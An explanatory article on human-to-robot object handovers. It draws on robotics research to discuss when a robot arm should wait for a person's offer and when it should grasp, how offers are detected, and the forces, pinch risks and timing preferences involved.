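# When a robot should wait for a human handover instead of taking an object

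## What a handover is and what waiting means

A human-to-robot handover is a joint action in which a person, the giver, passes an object to a robot, the receiver. Suppose a worker at an assembly bench is holding a metal bracket that a robot arm across the bench has to fit to a frame next. The worker may be about to hold the bracket out, may still be filing a burr off its edge, or may have put it down for a moment to look for a screw. The arm could keep still with its gripper open until the worker places the bracket in it, move to meet the worker's hand once the hand comes forward, or close on the bracket wherever it is. The last option might save a few seconds, but it might also trap a finger.

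Engineers settling such cases can learn a lot from research on how people hand things to each other, but some of its findings are easy to misread when a robot replaces one of the people.

### Before and after the first touch

*Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020), a review of the robotics literature, divides a handover into two phases at the moment the receiver first touches the object. In the pre-handover phase, the partners agree by speech, gaze or gesture that an object will change hands, the giver grasps it and brings it forward, and the receiver often starts to reach before it arrives. The physical handover lasts from the first touch until the giver has let go completely, so both partners hold the object throughout, and the forces between them arise in this phase. Between people, the physical handover takes about 500 milliseconds on average, according to *Data-driven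 Grip Force Variation in Robot-Human Handovers* (2023). Most of the waiting in a handover therefore happens before the receiver touches the object.

Movement scientists divide the handover into finer phases. *A systematic review of handover actions in human dyads* (Kopnarski, Rudisch and Voelcker-Rehage, 2023) uses four: the giver reaches for the object and grasps it, the giver transports it, both people hold it during the transfer, and then both go on to their next actions. The review includes the last phase because it affects the earlier ones. Givers who know what the receiver will do with an object choose their grip to suit that use, and they tend to leave any handle free.

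Either partner can start a handover. A mechanic lying under a car starts one as the receiver by asking for a wrench, which Ortenzi and colleagues call a request for an object. A chef starts one as the giver by holding out a spoon to the sous-chef, meaning "stir this", which is a request for a task. Either the worker or the robot could start the handover of the bracket. If the worker wants the robot to fit it, the worker will offer it unprompted. But if only the robot's schedule calls for the bracket, the worker may not know that the robot needs it, and a robot that waits silently could wait a long time.

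Passing an object from hand to hand is direct transfer, and passing it by way of a surface is indirect transfer. *Hand It Over or Set It Down*, by Choi, Chen and colleagues, gives the example of waiters, who may hand a dish to the guest, set it on the table, or present a tray to take it from. Ortenzi and colleagues observe that indirect transfer gives the receiver more freedom over when to pick up the object and how to grip it, while direct transfer can spare the receiver some movement. Using a table also avoids having a person's fingers and a robot's gripper on a small object at the same time, but the robot then has to know that the person has finished with the object.

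### How people agree on what, when and where

Strabala, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Seamless Human–Robot Handovers*, separate the physical actions of a handover from the agreement it requires. The physical actions are approaching, reaching and transferring the object. During these actions, the partners also settle that a handover will happen, what will be handed over, and when and where.

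The group filmed five pairs of strangers. One partner fetched household objects for the other, who was reading a magazine or packing a box. In 58% of trials the giver came close and moved the object towards the receiver's hand, and the receiver took it. In another 34% the giver held the object out from further away and the receiver reached for it as well. In the remaining trials, about 7%, the receiver held out a hand and waited without looking up, and the giver came over and put the object into it. A robot that keeps still with an open gripper copies that busy receiver. Five pairs is too small a sample for the exact percentages to be reliable, but the trials show that people do sometimes receive objects with a motionless hand, though not often.

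A larger study followed 27 pairs who put away groceries and packed a picnic basket. The researchers logged gaze, position and object locations ten times a second and identified four conditions that came just before a reach. First, the reaching hand had received nothing in the previous three seconds, and neither partner had just passed anything by way of the table. Second, the giver held an object and was not facing away. Third, the giver then turned to face the receiver, who was looking towards the giver. Fourth, the giver was looking at the object or the receiver. When all four held, a handover followed in 89% of cases. The rule predicted 82% of reaches in data kept back for testing, which is probably the fairer measure of its accuracy. People have usually agreed on when to hand over an object before an arm moves. Most of the errors came from givers who gave no sign beforehand and simply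 held the object out, expecting the partner to take it when able.

The agreement need not follow a fixed order. In a bucket chain at a fire, people time each pass by the rhythm of the work, without signalling. The mechanic under the car keeps an open hand out, and the handover happens when the assistant lays the wrench in it. Someone giving out flyers on a pavement stretches out an arm before the passer-by has agreed, and the joint commitment forms only when the passer-by reaches back or meets the other's eye. In both cases, the extended hand is a proposal until the partner responds.

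### The giver guards the object, the receiver sets the pace

Once both partners hold the object, the giver's grip loosens as the receiver's tightens, and the weight passes to the receiver. The giver keeps gripping for a moment even when almost no load is left, which is why *Handover Control for Human-Robot and Robot-Robot Collaboration* treats the giver as responsible for the object's safety. The receiver adjusts how fast the load transfers to suit the object's weight. *A Human-Inspired Controller for Fluid Human-Robot Handovers* reports that the researchers who measured this adjustment concluded from it that the receiver controls the timing.

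In *Humans adjust their grip force when passing an object* (Controzzi, Singh and colleagues, 2018), fourteen people held out a small object fitted with force sensors while an experimenter reached for it at a slow, medium or fast speed, in random order. At every speed, the givers began to let go in step with the moment of contact, and they let go faster when the reach was faster. They evidently watched the hand approach and prepared to release the object. When the researchers blindfolded them, they began to let go late, by an amount that depended on the speed of the reach.

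The receiver controls the pace of a half-second exchange that both partners have already agreed to. The givers in this experiment had instructions to hold the object out, keep the arm still and let the experimenter take it, so they had made their offer before the measurement began. The partners decide together when the exchange may start, except in the mechanic's case, where the giver decides alone. The finding that receivers set the timing therefore doesn't mean that a robot receiver may choose when to take an object. The evidence is also thin. The systematic review by Kopnarski and colleagues found only ten studies that met its criteria, with 189 participants in total, most of them young and right-handed.

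A worker who is looking at a workpiece has little warning of an approaching gripper, so they are closer to the blindfolded givers than to the sighted ones. If the blindfold result carries over to robots, the worker would let go late, and an arm that had already begun to withdraw would pull against a closed hand. Ortenzi and colleagues warn that a receiving robot that pulls too hard or at the wrong time can drag the person along with the object.

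### Offered, in use, or lying within reach

A person is offering an object when they present it and are ready to let go of it. A worker who lifts a bracket to the light to inspect an edge appears to the robot to be presenting it, but doesn't intend to let go, so this is not an offer.

The bracket can be in the worker's hand and on offer, in the worker's hand and still in use, or on the bench within the worker's reach. Use includes filing, inspecting, and holding the bracket while thinking. The bench case is difficult because a bracket the worker has put down for the robot looks the same as one the worker has put down for two seconds. The worker's earlier transfers may help a little. The pairs with the picnic basket did not mix direct and table transfers within the same few seconds, so a worker who has been leaving finished parts on the bench will probably leave the next one there too. But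 this is a guess based on habit, and it is weak evidence about any one bracket.

In these situations, the robot can be a stationary or a reactive receiver. A stationary receiver keeps still with an open gripper while the person places the object in it. A reactive receiver moves to meet the person's hand once it detects an offer. Detecting the offer is a separate problem. The argument for reacting is that people hold objects out in different ways, such as on a flat palm or in both hands, and the hand drifts while the robot's arm is approaching. *Object-Independent Human-to-Robot Handovers using Real Time Robotic Vision* (2020) points this out, and also requires that any contact with the person be low in impact and that the gripper not pinch the hand.

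Taking means that the robot grasps an object in a person's hand or immediate reach without being offered it. Kopnarski and colleagues made the same distinction when choosing which experiments to include. They required both partners to be active during the transfer, with the giver loosening their grip as the receiver tightens theirs, so pulling an object out of another person's hand did not qualify. This rule works just as well for classifying robot behaviour, because a robot that grips a bracket while a person is still filing it has not waited for the person to do the giver's part.

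Some designs are close to the line between waiting and taking. Li and Hauser, in *Predicting Object Transfer Position and Timing in Human-robot Handover Tasks*, propose that the robot predict where and when the person will present the object, so that it can reach out actively "instead of passively waiting". A correct prediction lets the robot respond promptly, but if the prediction is wrong, the arm moves toward someone who is still working, and unless it stops in time, the robot is trying to take the object.

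### What the robot waits for

How much a mistake matters depends partly on whether the person can pull their hand away. Transient contact is a brief bump that leaves the hand free to move. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps the hand against something, such as the bench or the other finger of the gripper. Safety standards set separate limits for the two types of contact.

Once the worker holds out the bracket, the robot has no reason to delay its approach. People tend to meet roughly midway, and the worker is already waiting with an arm outstretched. The robot still has to wait for the release, so it closes its gripper on the bracket but does not pull until the worker's grip has loosened. A robot that stays still to receive an object must also wait for the person to bring it the rest of the way.

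While the worker is using the bracket, waiting means keeping the arm out of the space where the worker's hands are busy and letting the worker start the handover. The robot can still move and signal in the meantime. Strabala and colleagues recommend that a receiving robot approach with its arms close to its body, reach out when the person does, and, if the person does not reach, extend an open hand to show that it is ready. The worker can ignore this request, but it is hard to know when the robot should make it. Huang, Cakmak and Mutlu, in *Adaptive Coordination Strategies for Human-Robot Handovers*, note that people naturally monitor their partner's pace and workload and adapt their handovers accordingly. A robot that did the same would hold its gripper back until the worker paused filing, and even then would keep it well short of the file.

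When the bracket is on the bench, the robot can't feel the worker's grip or wait for a release. It has to wait until the worker has given the bracket up and moved their hand clear of it. The hand can still come back, and if it does so as the gripper descends, the gripper clamps it against the hard surface instead of just bumping it. Convention can remove much of the doubt about whether the worker has given the bracket up, as it does in the bucket chain. If everyone at the bench knows that parts in the left-hand tray are for the robot, putting a bracket there counts as offering it, and the robot only has to wait for the hand to leave.

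An engineer who programs the arm by hand can write in such conditions, for example that the arm must not extend until the camera system reports an offer, or pull until the measured load has shifted. A robot may instead run a learned policy, a neural network trained on demonstrations or by trial and error to map sensor readings to motions. One kind, the vision-language-action model, takes camera images and a worded instruction and outputs the motions directly. Such a network can run without an explicit waiting condition, and by default it has none that an engineer could identify. Whether the arm waits while the worker is still filing a bracket then depends on what the network learned in training, and an instruction such as "fit the bracket to the frame" does not mention the worker.

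## How a robot tells that an object is being offered

A camera can record a person holding out an object, but until the robot touches the object, no sensor can measure whether the person is ready to let go. The robot has to infer this from the person's arms, eyes, voice and fingers, which can all give the same signals when the person isn't offering the object.

### The signals and where they mislead

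The most obvious signal is an arm stretching towards the robot with something in the hand. A depth camera records the distance to each point in its view, and software turns the image into a moving stick figure of the person's joints. In *Automated detection of handovers using kinematic features*, Pan, Skjervøy and colleagues (2017) used such figures to describe the giver's movement by 22 features, including joint angles, the distances between joints and the distances from the joints to the receiver. They trained a support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between two classes of examples, to separate handovers from other motions. Its best accuracy was 97.5%, and four mathematical forms of the boundary did equally well.

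That accuracy depends on which other motions the robot has to distinguish from handovers. In *Early Detection of Human Handover Intentions in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Khanna, Rajabi and colleagues (2025) made these motions as similar to handovers as they could. Fifteen people sat across a table from a robot and picked up a sponge from the same spot in every trial. Depending on the instruction, they put it down near the robot, put it down at a middle position for the robot to collect, or handed it to the robot above that middle position. All three actions began in the same way, so the early arm movement was of little use in telling them apart.

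The researchers compared hand position, gaze and brain activity as predictors of a handover. They measured the probability that a classifier would score a random handover above a random non-handover, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect classifier. A small neural network reached 0.80 using gaze 1.75 seconds after the signal to start, and using hand position after 2.75 seconds. Only gaze reached 0.90. Brain activity, recorded through a cap of electrodes, never sustained a score of 0.70. People took up to a second to start moving after the signal, so the gap between gaze and hand position matters more than the exact times. Participants looked at the robot for about a third of the time when they were going to hand it the sponge, and about half that share when they were not.

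Khanna and colleagues measured gaze with special glasses, though an ordinary camera can estimate it less precisely. Gaze misleads a robot when a worker glances at its arm only because the arm moved. In the picnic basket study, *Learning the Communication of Intent Prior to Physical Collaboration*, Strabala, Lee and colleagues found that the partners looked at each other before only 43% of the givers' reaches. That is well above the 11% in randomly chosen moments, but a robot that required eye contact would miss more than half the offers.

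The same recordings are evidence against using distance to rule out offers. In more than half of the cases, the giver held out the object while the partner was over 1.5 metres away, too far for a direct handover. A robot that watches only the space within its reach would miss the start of such an offer.

A robot needs only a microphone and speech recognition to pick up speech, but speech is a less reliable signal of an offer than it seems. The pairs with the picnic basket spoke only to say which object they wanted and did the rest without words, so silence is poor evidence that no offer is coming. A worker who says "here's the bracket" may also be talking to a colleague rather than the robot.

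A robot can easily detect that a hand is still by comparing its position in successive images. People hold an object still so that a partner can take it, but also to read a label or look for a crack.

A robot can learn more from an object's angle and the person's grip about how to take the object than about whether it is being offered. For example, in the experiment in *Object Handover Prediction using Gaussian Processes clustered with Trajectory Classification* (2017), one person passed a cylinder to another in ten combinations of grasp and final orientation, and the early hand movement was enough to predict the orientation at the transfer. Still, a bracket lying on an open palm is probably being offered, because few people work on a part that way. A pinch grip is more ambiguous, since people use it both to file a part and to hand it over.

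Wearable sensors can detect muscle activity before the hand exerts measurable force. The survey *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) notes that these sensors and eye trackers can be intrusive and need calibration for each user. A worker might accept this during an experiment but not on every shift.

### A waiting rule written out in full

Engineers can combine several of these signals into an explicit rule. *Human Grasp Classification for Reactive Human-to-Robot Handovers* (Yang, Paxton and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2020) does this for a robot arm that takes small blocks from a person's hand. The robot reacts to the person, but it starts moving only after certain conditions hold.

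A depth camera locates the hand, and a neural network assigns the cloud of points measured around it to one of seven classes. Five are ways of holding a block: on an open palm, pinched from the top, bottom or side, or lifted. The other two are empty hands. The training set contained 151,551 images of eight people. Looking at the whole hand helps because fingers hide small objects. When a person pinched a block from the side, the network recognised that the hand held something in 87.5% of cases, compared with 6.8% for a standard object detector.

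The program checks the situation ten times a second. Slightly simplified, it follows these steps:

1. The arm waits at its home position unless the hand is over the table, holds an object and is still.
2. If the gripper is within 20 centimetres of either hand and outside the approach region, the arm backs off to the home position. The approach region is a cone-shaped space through which the gripper may close in on the object.
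3. Once the waiting conditions hold, the program picks a grasp that suits the person's grip and plans a collision-free path to a point just short of the object.
4. If the object moves too far from where the camera first located it, the arm stops and the program looks for a new grasp.
5. From the end of the path, the gripper moves in through the approach region and closes.

The hand counts as still when it has moved less than a set distance since the last check and the camera has tracked it for at least five checks (half a second). Read literally, this rule only requires the hand to be in view for that half second, so a hand that had been moving over the table could pass the test soon after it stopped.

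The fifth step is the other weak point. The gripper may block the camera's view of the object as it approaches, so the program completes this last movement without checking its conditions. A person can interrupt the robot by moving their hand before this step, but once it begins the robot won't stop, and a person who changes their mind has to move their fingers clear.

### What happened when people used it

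Yang and colleagues first compared three versions of the system. The baseline always used the same grasp direction, the second chose a direction from an estimate of the hand's pose, and the third used the grasp classifier. Nine volunteers then tried the full system in three rounds. In the table, planning success is the share of planned approaches that brought the arm to its position just short of the object, and grasp success is the share of grasp attempts that got the block.

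| Test | Planning success | Grasp success | Duration of a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 42.1% | 66.7% | 21.6 s |
| Hand-pose estimate | 29.6% | 80.0% | 36.5 s |
| Grasp classifier | 64.3% | 100% | 18.3 s |
| Volunteers, free choice of grip | 32.7% | 67.3% | 26.9 s |
| Volunteers, attentive | 40.0% | 90.0% | 24.8 s |
| Volunteers, distracted | 29.8% | 67.9% | 27.0 s |

All three versions used the same waiting rule, so the rise from 66.7% to 100% shows the value of knowing how the person holds the block. The comparison does not test whether waiting for a still hand is better than some other condition.

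In the first round, the volunteers knew that the robot would take a block only from a still hand, and they could hold the block however they liked. Before the second round, the researchers showed them the five grips the network could recognise. In the third, the volunteers handed over blocks while counting the faces in a music video. Distraction probably explains the fall from 90.0% in the second round to 67.9% in the third, because the volunteers already knew the grips by then. But they did just as badly in the first round, when they weren't distracted but hadn't yet been shown the grips. Reliable handovers seem to have needed a giver who was paying attention and had learned what the robot could recognise.

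Nine people each handed over four blocks per round, for a total of 36 handovers. The success rates are consistent with 36 grasps in 40 attempts in the attentive round and 36 in 53 in the distracted one, so failed attempts rose from about 4 to about 17. In each failed attempt, the gripper closed near someone's fingers without getting the block. Several volunteers complained of pinched fingers in the distracted round. One switched to holding the block on an open palm to reduce the risk of failure, and another had to look up at the robot about every ten seconds. Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to grasp positions that the arm could barely reach and to hands that drifted while the volunteers watched the video.

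A person may hold an object still without offering it. The distracted volunteers meant to give up their blocks at some point, but holding still did not show that they were ready for the gripper at that moment. The worker with the bracket is a harder case. If they stop to inspect an edge while holding it over the bench, their hand meets all three conditions: it is over the table, holds an object and is still. The robot then has no reason to keep waiting, so the arm moves to take a part that the worker means to keep. The study did not test the rule in this situation, since everyone in it was there to hand over blocks.

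### Two errors and one threshold

A robot can reach for an object that the person means to keep, or it can miss a real offer and leave the person holding out the object. Most detectors score how much the scene looks like an offer, and the robot moves when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false detections but makes the robot miss more real offers.

Suppose a worker holds up a bracket in front of the robot 100 times in a shift. In 40 cases it is an offer, and in the other 60 the worker is inspecting the part or thinking. With invented but plausible numbers, a detector might perform like this:

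| Threshold | Real offers accepted | Real offers missed | False offers acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38 | 2 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 34 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 24 | 16 | 1 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 prevents 12 false reaches but causes 4 more missed offers. Raising it again to 0.9 prevents only 5 more false reaches and causes another 10 missed offers. Whether the second increase is worthwhile depends on how bad a false reach is compared with the delay from a missed offer.

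How often people make offers also matters. At a threshold of 0.7, this detector accepts 85% of real offers and acts on 10% of movements that only look like offers. If a worker makes 20 offers a shift and holds up parts for inspection 300 times, the detector will accept 17 offers and reach wrongly 30 times. Most of its reaches will be mistakes, even though its error rates have not changed. Accuracy measured in a laboratory where nearly every movement was a handover is therefore a poor guide to how often the robot will reach wrongly at a busy bench.

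The half second in the NVIDIA rule is also a threshold. Requiring two seconds of real stillness would screen out short inspections, but it would add about a second and a half to every handover, and a worker could still study a bracket for more than two seconds.

### Inferring intent from video and language

Adding a better signal can reduce one error without increasing the other. Sun, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-D Video Generation for Improving Human-to-Robot Object Handover Prediction*, combine gaze with the speed at which the object approaches the camera. A network estimates from video of the face how confident it is that the person's gaze signals an offer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is

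S = σ(1.0 × gaze + 2.5 × speed),

where speed is in metres per second and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The robot starts its reach when S is at least 0.80. By this formula, a person whose gaze scores the full 1 triggers the robot by moving the object forward at about 0.15 metres per second. Without any gaze signal, the object has to approach at about 0.55 metres per second, which is a brisk reach. A worker who quickly pushes a part forward without looking up could still set off the arm.

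On recorded clips, a version that used only the object's movement raised a false alarm in 77.3% of the cases without an offer. Adding gaze cut that to 13.6%. The published percentages fit a test set of 110 clips, 22 of them without an offer. If so, the number of real offers recognised barely changed, from 81 to 80 out of 88. In trials with a real arm, the robot responded to 54 of 60 offers and to 2 of 30 unrelated movements, compared with 25 of 30 without the intention check. Thirty movements is a small sample, so the true rate of response to unrelated movements could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 22%.

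Sun and colleagues also varied the threshold. The false-positive rate was 72.5% at 0.60, where a moderately confident gaze reading is enough to count as an offer even if the object isn't moving. At 0.90 the rate fell to 9.8%, but the robot often missed the offer, and the person and robot ended up waiting for each other.

The score in this system can rise but never fall, so that the robot doesn't switch back and forth when it briefly loses the gaze signal. This design calls for caution at a workbench, because if a worker glances at the robot while moving the bracket forward and then goes back to filing it, the score stays above the threshold. The NVIDIA rule is safer in this respect because it keeps checking its conditions until the final movement.

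*RHINO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) handles flickering signals differently: its humanoid robot acts only after its estimate of what a person wants has stayed the same for a set number of steps. The robot updates this estimate 30 times a second from body and hand posture, head position and the object nearest the hands. A different intention that lasts long enough can interrupt most actions. Here, too, the person's signal need not continue once the action has started. That seems too weak a condition for taking an object from someone's hand, because a person can withdraw an offer without signalling anything new.

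Other systems predict where the body will go next. *Enhancing Context-Aware Human Motion Prediction for Efficient Robot Handovers* (2025) adds an estimate of the person's intention to this prediction and reduces the average error across the body from 35.5 to 16.5 centimetres. That may be accurate enough to start planning a path early, but it is not accurate enough to place a gripper next to fingers, since the NVIDIA rule treats anything under 20 centimetres as too close.

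Vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, can interpret a wider range of signals. In *GIVE*, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), a robot picks up the object a person points at and then waits for an open palm before delivering it. Once the person has held a gesture for one second, the model describes it and writes an instruction for the policy that moves the arm. The robot completed 80% of its handovers this way, while the same policy without this guidance completed none of 30. Most of those failures happened before the handover, when the robot chose the wrong object or failed to grasp it, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the model judges readiness. The robot is also giving objects rather than receiving them, and an empty open palm is a much clearer sign than a hand holding a bracket. The model describes the gesture only once per phase of the task, so a robot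 receiving objects would need something faster to notice that the person had changed their mind.

Work on spoken instructions has mostly dealt with robots as givers too. *Intent-Handover* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2025) uses speech and a view of the scene to work out which object a person wants and which part to leave free for their hand. A receiving robot could use the same technique to work out which bracket a worker means, but a worker who says "you can have this one when I'm done" has identified the bracket without yet offering it. Policies that learn their timing from demonstrations can also mistime a handover. *Learning to Assist* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one starting a handover before the person was ready.

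All detectors need examples of people who look as if they are offering something but aren't. In *Understanding Preferred Robot Reaction Times for Human-Robot Handovers*, Leusmann, Felder and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the joint movements of people in 1,200 handovers, and it classified 92.78% of the test frames correctly. But every recording was of a handover, so the network learned to tell the stages of a handover apart and had no examples of someone holding up a part to inspect it. The researchers call for labelled recordings of movements that resemble handovers. Roughly 20% of the clips collected by Sun and colleagues contain no offer, and some of these show ambiguous gestures or reaches with little eye contact. For a robot at an assembly bench, the most useful additions would be recordings of hours of ordinary work in which people file, turn and inspect parts and hand over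 only a few of them.

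## How the robot takes hold, and what waiting costs in time and comfort

After the robot detects an offer, its gripper must reach the object, close on it beside the giver's fingers and carry it away. *Reactive Human-to-Robot Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* (Yang, Paxton and colleagues, 2020) describes how one robot arm with a two-finger gripper does this. The system came after the NVIDIA group's block-taking robot and takes almost anything the gripper can hold, including newspapers, mugs and scissors.

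### Up to the standoff pose

The program can plan a grasp without identifying the object. A camera next to the robot records colour and depth, and the program keeps only the points within 20 centimetres of the giver's palm. A neural network marks some of these points as hand, and the program treats the rest as object. A second network generates gripper positions around the object and scores how well each would hold it. The program then discards every position in which the gripper would collide with the hand.

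When the network mistook the object for part of the hand in tests, the arm found nothing to grasp and stayed away, which is harmless. If the network mistook a finger for part of the object, the arm could try to grasp the finger. Yang and colleagues report no case of this, but they expect to retrain the network for unfamiliar clothing and skin tones, so an engineer should at least test it on work gloves.

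The arm first moves to a standoff pose, 10 centimetres back from the chosen grasp. The program updates this pose about ten times a second, so the arm follows if the person turns the object. Because hands drift, the best-scoring grasp keeps changing, and following every change would make the arm jerk about in front of the person, so the program favours poses close to the previous one. It also checks each path for collisions before the arm moves, to avoid hitting the person's hand or forearm. If the person changes their mind and lowers the object below the table, the arm returns to its home position.

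### The last 15 centimetres

From the standoff pose, the gripper moves forward and closes without further correction from the camera. Engineers call this an open-loop movement. The program shifts each grasp 5 centimetres further forward so that the gripper pushes into the object and grips it firmly. Together with the 10-centimetre standoff, this makes the uncorrected movement about 15 centimetres long.

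The push works only if the person gives way, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Someone holding out a cereal box can bend their elbow, but a worker steadying a bracket against the bench cannot give way. The gripper would press harder and harder on the bracket and the hand behind it until something slipped or the arm stopped.

This movement is also the hardest for the robot to correct. The gripper can block the camera's view, as with the block-taking robot, but even a clear view would help only a little because the system refreshes its grasps about five times a second. A gripper moving at 20 centimetres per second would travel 4 centimetres between updates, about the width of two fingers. A force sensor would react faster, but only after contact. The person can't make up for this either, because people take about 150 milliseconds to react to a touch, and the gripper would move another 3 centimetres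 in that time. Slowing the gripper to 5 centimetres per second would cut the distance between updates to 1 centimetre, but the last 15 centimetres would then take 3 seconds instead of 0.75.

The gripper can catch a finger when it closes, as happened to the distracted volunteers in the block experiment. It can also miss the object. In tests with a toy mayonnaise bottle, it sometimes closed on the air beside the bottle because the depth measurements were noisy near the edge. A giver who took the closing as a signal to let go would then drop the bottle. Leusmann and colleagues found that people were unsure when their robot's gripper would close, so they added a one-second chime to announce it. A chime like this should help people keep their fingers clear, but it could also prompt them to let go of an object the gripper is about to miss.

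### How often it worked

In the main test, one person handed over a plastic banana, the bottle and a toy cereal box, each at three different angles, until the robot had succeeded three times with each object at each angle. It succeeded 90% of the time, which fits 27 successes in 30 attempts, and a handover took 11.4 seconds on average. When the person turned the object by up to 90 degrees after the arm had started moving, the success rate fell to 69% and the average time rose to 15.4 seconds.

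Six members of the laboratory then each handed the robot ten household objects. The success rate, averaged over the objects, was 81.8%. The robot took the newspaper, plate, remote control and towel on the first attempt every time. The published rates imply that it needed 12 attempts to take the pen from all six people, 11 for the mug and 9 for the spoon. A pen or spoon leaves little room beside the giver's fingers, so many of the repeat attempts were with objects where a miss was most likely to catch a finger.

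Yang and colleagues report that the gripper avoided everyone's hands, and one participant was confident that it would not pinch. That is encouraging, but the reported rates imply only 78 attempts, so even with no contacts, the true contact rate could plausibly be as high as 4%. The participants were also colleagues who knew that the robot would reach for the object once it was still.

### Sharing the load and letting go

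While the person and the robot are both holding the object, the person needs some sign that the robot has it, and the robot needs some sign that the person has let go. The NVIDIA sequence, as described, doesn't separately check that the person has let go. Once the gripper has closed around something, the arm carries it away, pulling the person's hand along if they are still holding on.

In *Fast Handovers with a Robot Character*, Pan, Knoop and colleagues describe a safer sequence for a robot with a cartoon bear's head and a soft five-fingered hand. After closing its hand, the robot checks whether it is holding the object. If not, it backs away and tries again. Otherwise, it starts to withdraw its arm, with the joints set to yield easily. If it detects that the person is still pulling, it makes the joints yield even more easily, slows down and waits for the person to let go.

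Pan, Croft and Niemeyer (2018), in *Exploration of Geometry and Forces Occurring within Human-to-Robot Handovers*, measured how hard a receiving robot pulls. Twenty-two people each handed a 250-gram baton to a robot arm 24 times. The arm held the baton with an electromagnet, and a sensor recorded the force between the arm and the giver.

The robot's peak pull averaged 5.5 newtons, roughly the weight of a half-litre bottle of water and just over twice the weight of the baton. In an earlier experiment between people, the receiver's peak pull exceeded the object's weight by only 2.4%. Pan and colleagues describe the difference as nearly a hundredfold, but the people used heavier batons, so in newtons it is closer to 35- to 50-fold. The robot's pulls also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7.1 newtons, so some were probably much harder than the average.

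Doubling the speed at which the robot's arm withdrew, from 10 to 20 centimetres per second, nearly doubled the peak force. At the lower speed, the pull peaked 147 milliseconds after the arm began to withdraw, which is about how long a person needs to react to a touch. At the higher speed it peaked much sooner, so the arm overcame the giver's grip before the giver could respond. Several participants said the robot yanked the baton out of their hand. The higher speed saved half a second over the initial 10-centimetre retraction.

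A pull of 5.5 newtons is unlikely to injure anyone by itself, but the worker's bracket has a burr on its edge, which a sudden pull could drag across their fingers. Pan and colleagues recommend limiting the retraction speed at least until the robot can tell that the person has let go. The forces also fell as people practised, but the experiment can't show whether this was because they came to trust the robot and let go sooner or because they learned to predict its movements. The robot used a magnet instead of a gripper with fingers, so the experiment also can't show how often a gripper pinches.

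### Careful contact can feel worse

*Evaluating Social Perception of Human-to-Robot Handovers Using the Robot Social Attributes Scale* (Pan, Croft and Niemeyer, 2018) reports how the same participants rated the robot after every three handovers. In half the trials, the magnet switched on when it was 1 centimetre from the baton and snapped the baton in. In the other half, the arm pressed gently against the baton until the surfaces were flush before switching on the magnet.

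The researchers expected people to see the careful contact as more competent, but it scored 4.2 out of 7 for competence, compared with 5.2 for the quick snap. At the slow retraction speed, it also scored higher for discomfort, at 2.6 compared with 1.6. At the fast speed, the discomfort scores were about the same because the quick snap had become less comfortable. The peak pull after careful contact was only about half as strong, though, partly because the arm had been pushing just before it pulled. The change in force was similar for both kinds of contact.

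Pan and colleagues suggest that the push confused people because a human receiver signals "let go" by pulling. The videos show participants giving way when the arm pressed on the baton. This supports the assumption behind NVIDIA's 5-centimetre push, at least for people standing with their arm free. The results also show that comfort ratings are an unreliable guide to the forces on a person's hand, since an engineer who tuned this robot only for comfort would have chosen the snap.

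### How soon people want the robot to move

The robot with the bear's head started reaching when a person lifted a ring from its cradle. The arm moved towards the place where handovers usually happened and corrected its path as the ring approached. Eighteen Disney employees each gave the robot the ring 36 times and took it back 36 times. Pan and colleagues set the arm's average speed to 0.37, 0.57 or 0.69 metres per second, and its reaction time to 0.03, 0.25 or 0.75 seconds. The participants moved the ring at an average of 0.64 metres per second.

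Discomfort rose from 2.1 on a seven-point scale at the slowest speed to 2.5 at the fastest, which was slightly faster than the participants moved. The quarter-second delay, close to a human reaction time, gave the best overall impression. According to the text, people felt more discomfort with no delay and found the robot less warm with a long one. The published table swaps the scores for the shortest and longest delays, so it is unclear which delay had which effect, but the middle delay scored well in both versions. The ratings covered giving and receiving together, so the study can't show whether people wanted different timing when the robot was taking the ring.

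This experiment does not justify making a robot at a workbench reach as soon as someone picks up a part. In the experiment, lifting the ring always meant that a handover was coming, and the ring was 30 centimetres across, which kept people's fingers well away from the robot's hand. At the workbench, the worker lifts the bracket many times for reasons other than a handover, and their fingers are on the part that the robot needs to grip.

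Leusmann and colleagues studied when people prefer a robot to start moving to take an object from them. Twenty people, nearly all students, handed the robot a one-litre bottle 800 times in total. The robot started moving at one of five times, which averaged from 2.4 to 6.0 seconds after a chime told the person to begin. Participants rated each timing as too early, right or too late, and a straight line fitted to their ratings crossed "right" at 3.38 seconds.

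The 3.38 seconds before the robot reacted began with the chime and included the time people took to pick up the bottle. By the end of it, the person's arm was typically already on its way to the handover position, so people had not been holding out the bottle for all of that time. The robot then needed another 4.6 seconds to complete its movement, for a total of 8 seconds. The fitted line explained only 28% of the variation in the ratings. Timing affected ratings of competence and trust but had no clear effect on discomfort or on how fluent the handover felt. People could tell early from late, but a difference of a second or so seems to have mattered little to most of them.

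A short check before reaching takes little of the total time in both this system and NVIDIA's. The half second of tracking that the block-taking system required would be about 4% of the 11.4-second average in the main NVIDIA test, so removing such a check would save much less time than speeding up the rest. Yang and colleagues identify calculating the joint angles for each new grasp as one bottleneck. This calculation could run in parallel, which would save time without making the robot less careful about whether the person is ready.

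### When the person is busy

Waiting has greater drawbacks when the person has to finish something first. Huang and colleagues studied this with a robot that passed plates and cups from a drying rack to 24 people, who put them on a shelf. In the demanding version, each dish had an arithmetic problem on it, and the answer determined where the dish belonged.

The researchers compared three kinds of timing. With proactive timing, the robot fetched the next dish and held it out whether or not the person was ready. With reactive timing, it fetched the next dish only after the person had put the last one away. With adaptive timing, it kept working but slowed down or paused if the person took more than 1.36 seconds to carry a dish to the shelf or put it down.

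In the easy version, the timing made no detectable difference to speed or ratings. In the demanding version, proactive timing was fastest, adaptive came next and reactive was slowest. But people rated the proactive robot as the least fluent, intelligent, aware and patient. One person described the stress of still holding a plate and working on its problem while the robot presented the next plate. Another found the reactive robot almost too slow because they finished the arithmetic and then had to wait for a dish. The adaptive robot was rated as highly as the reactive one and lost less time.

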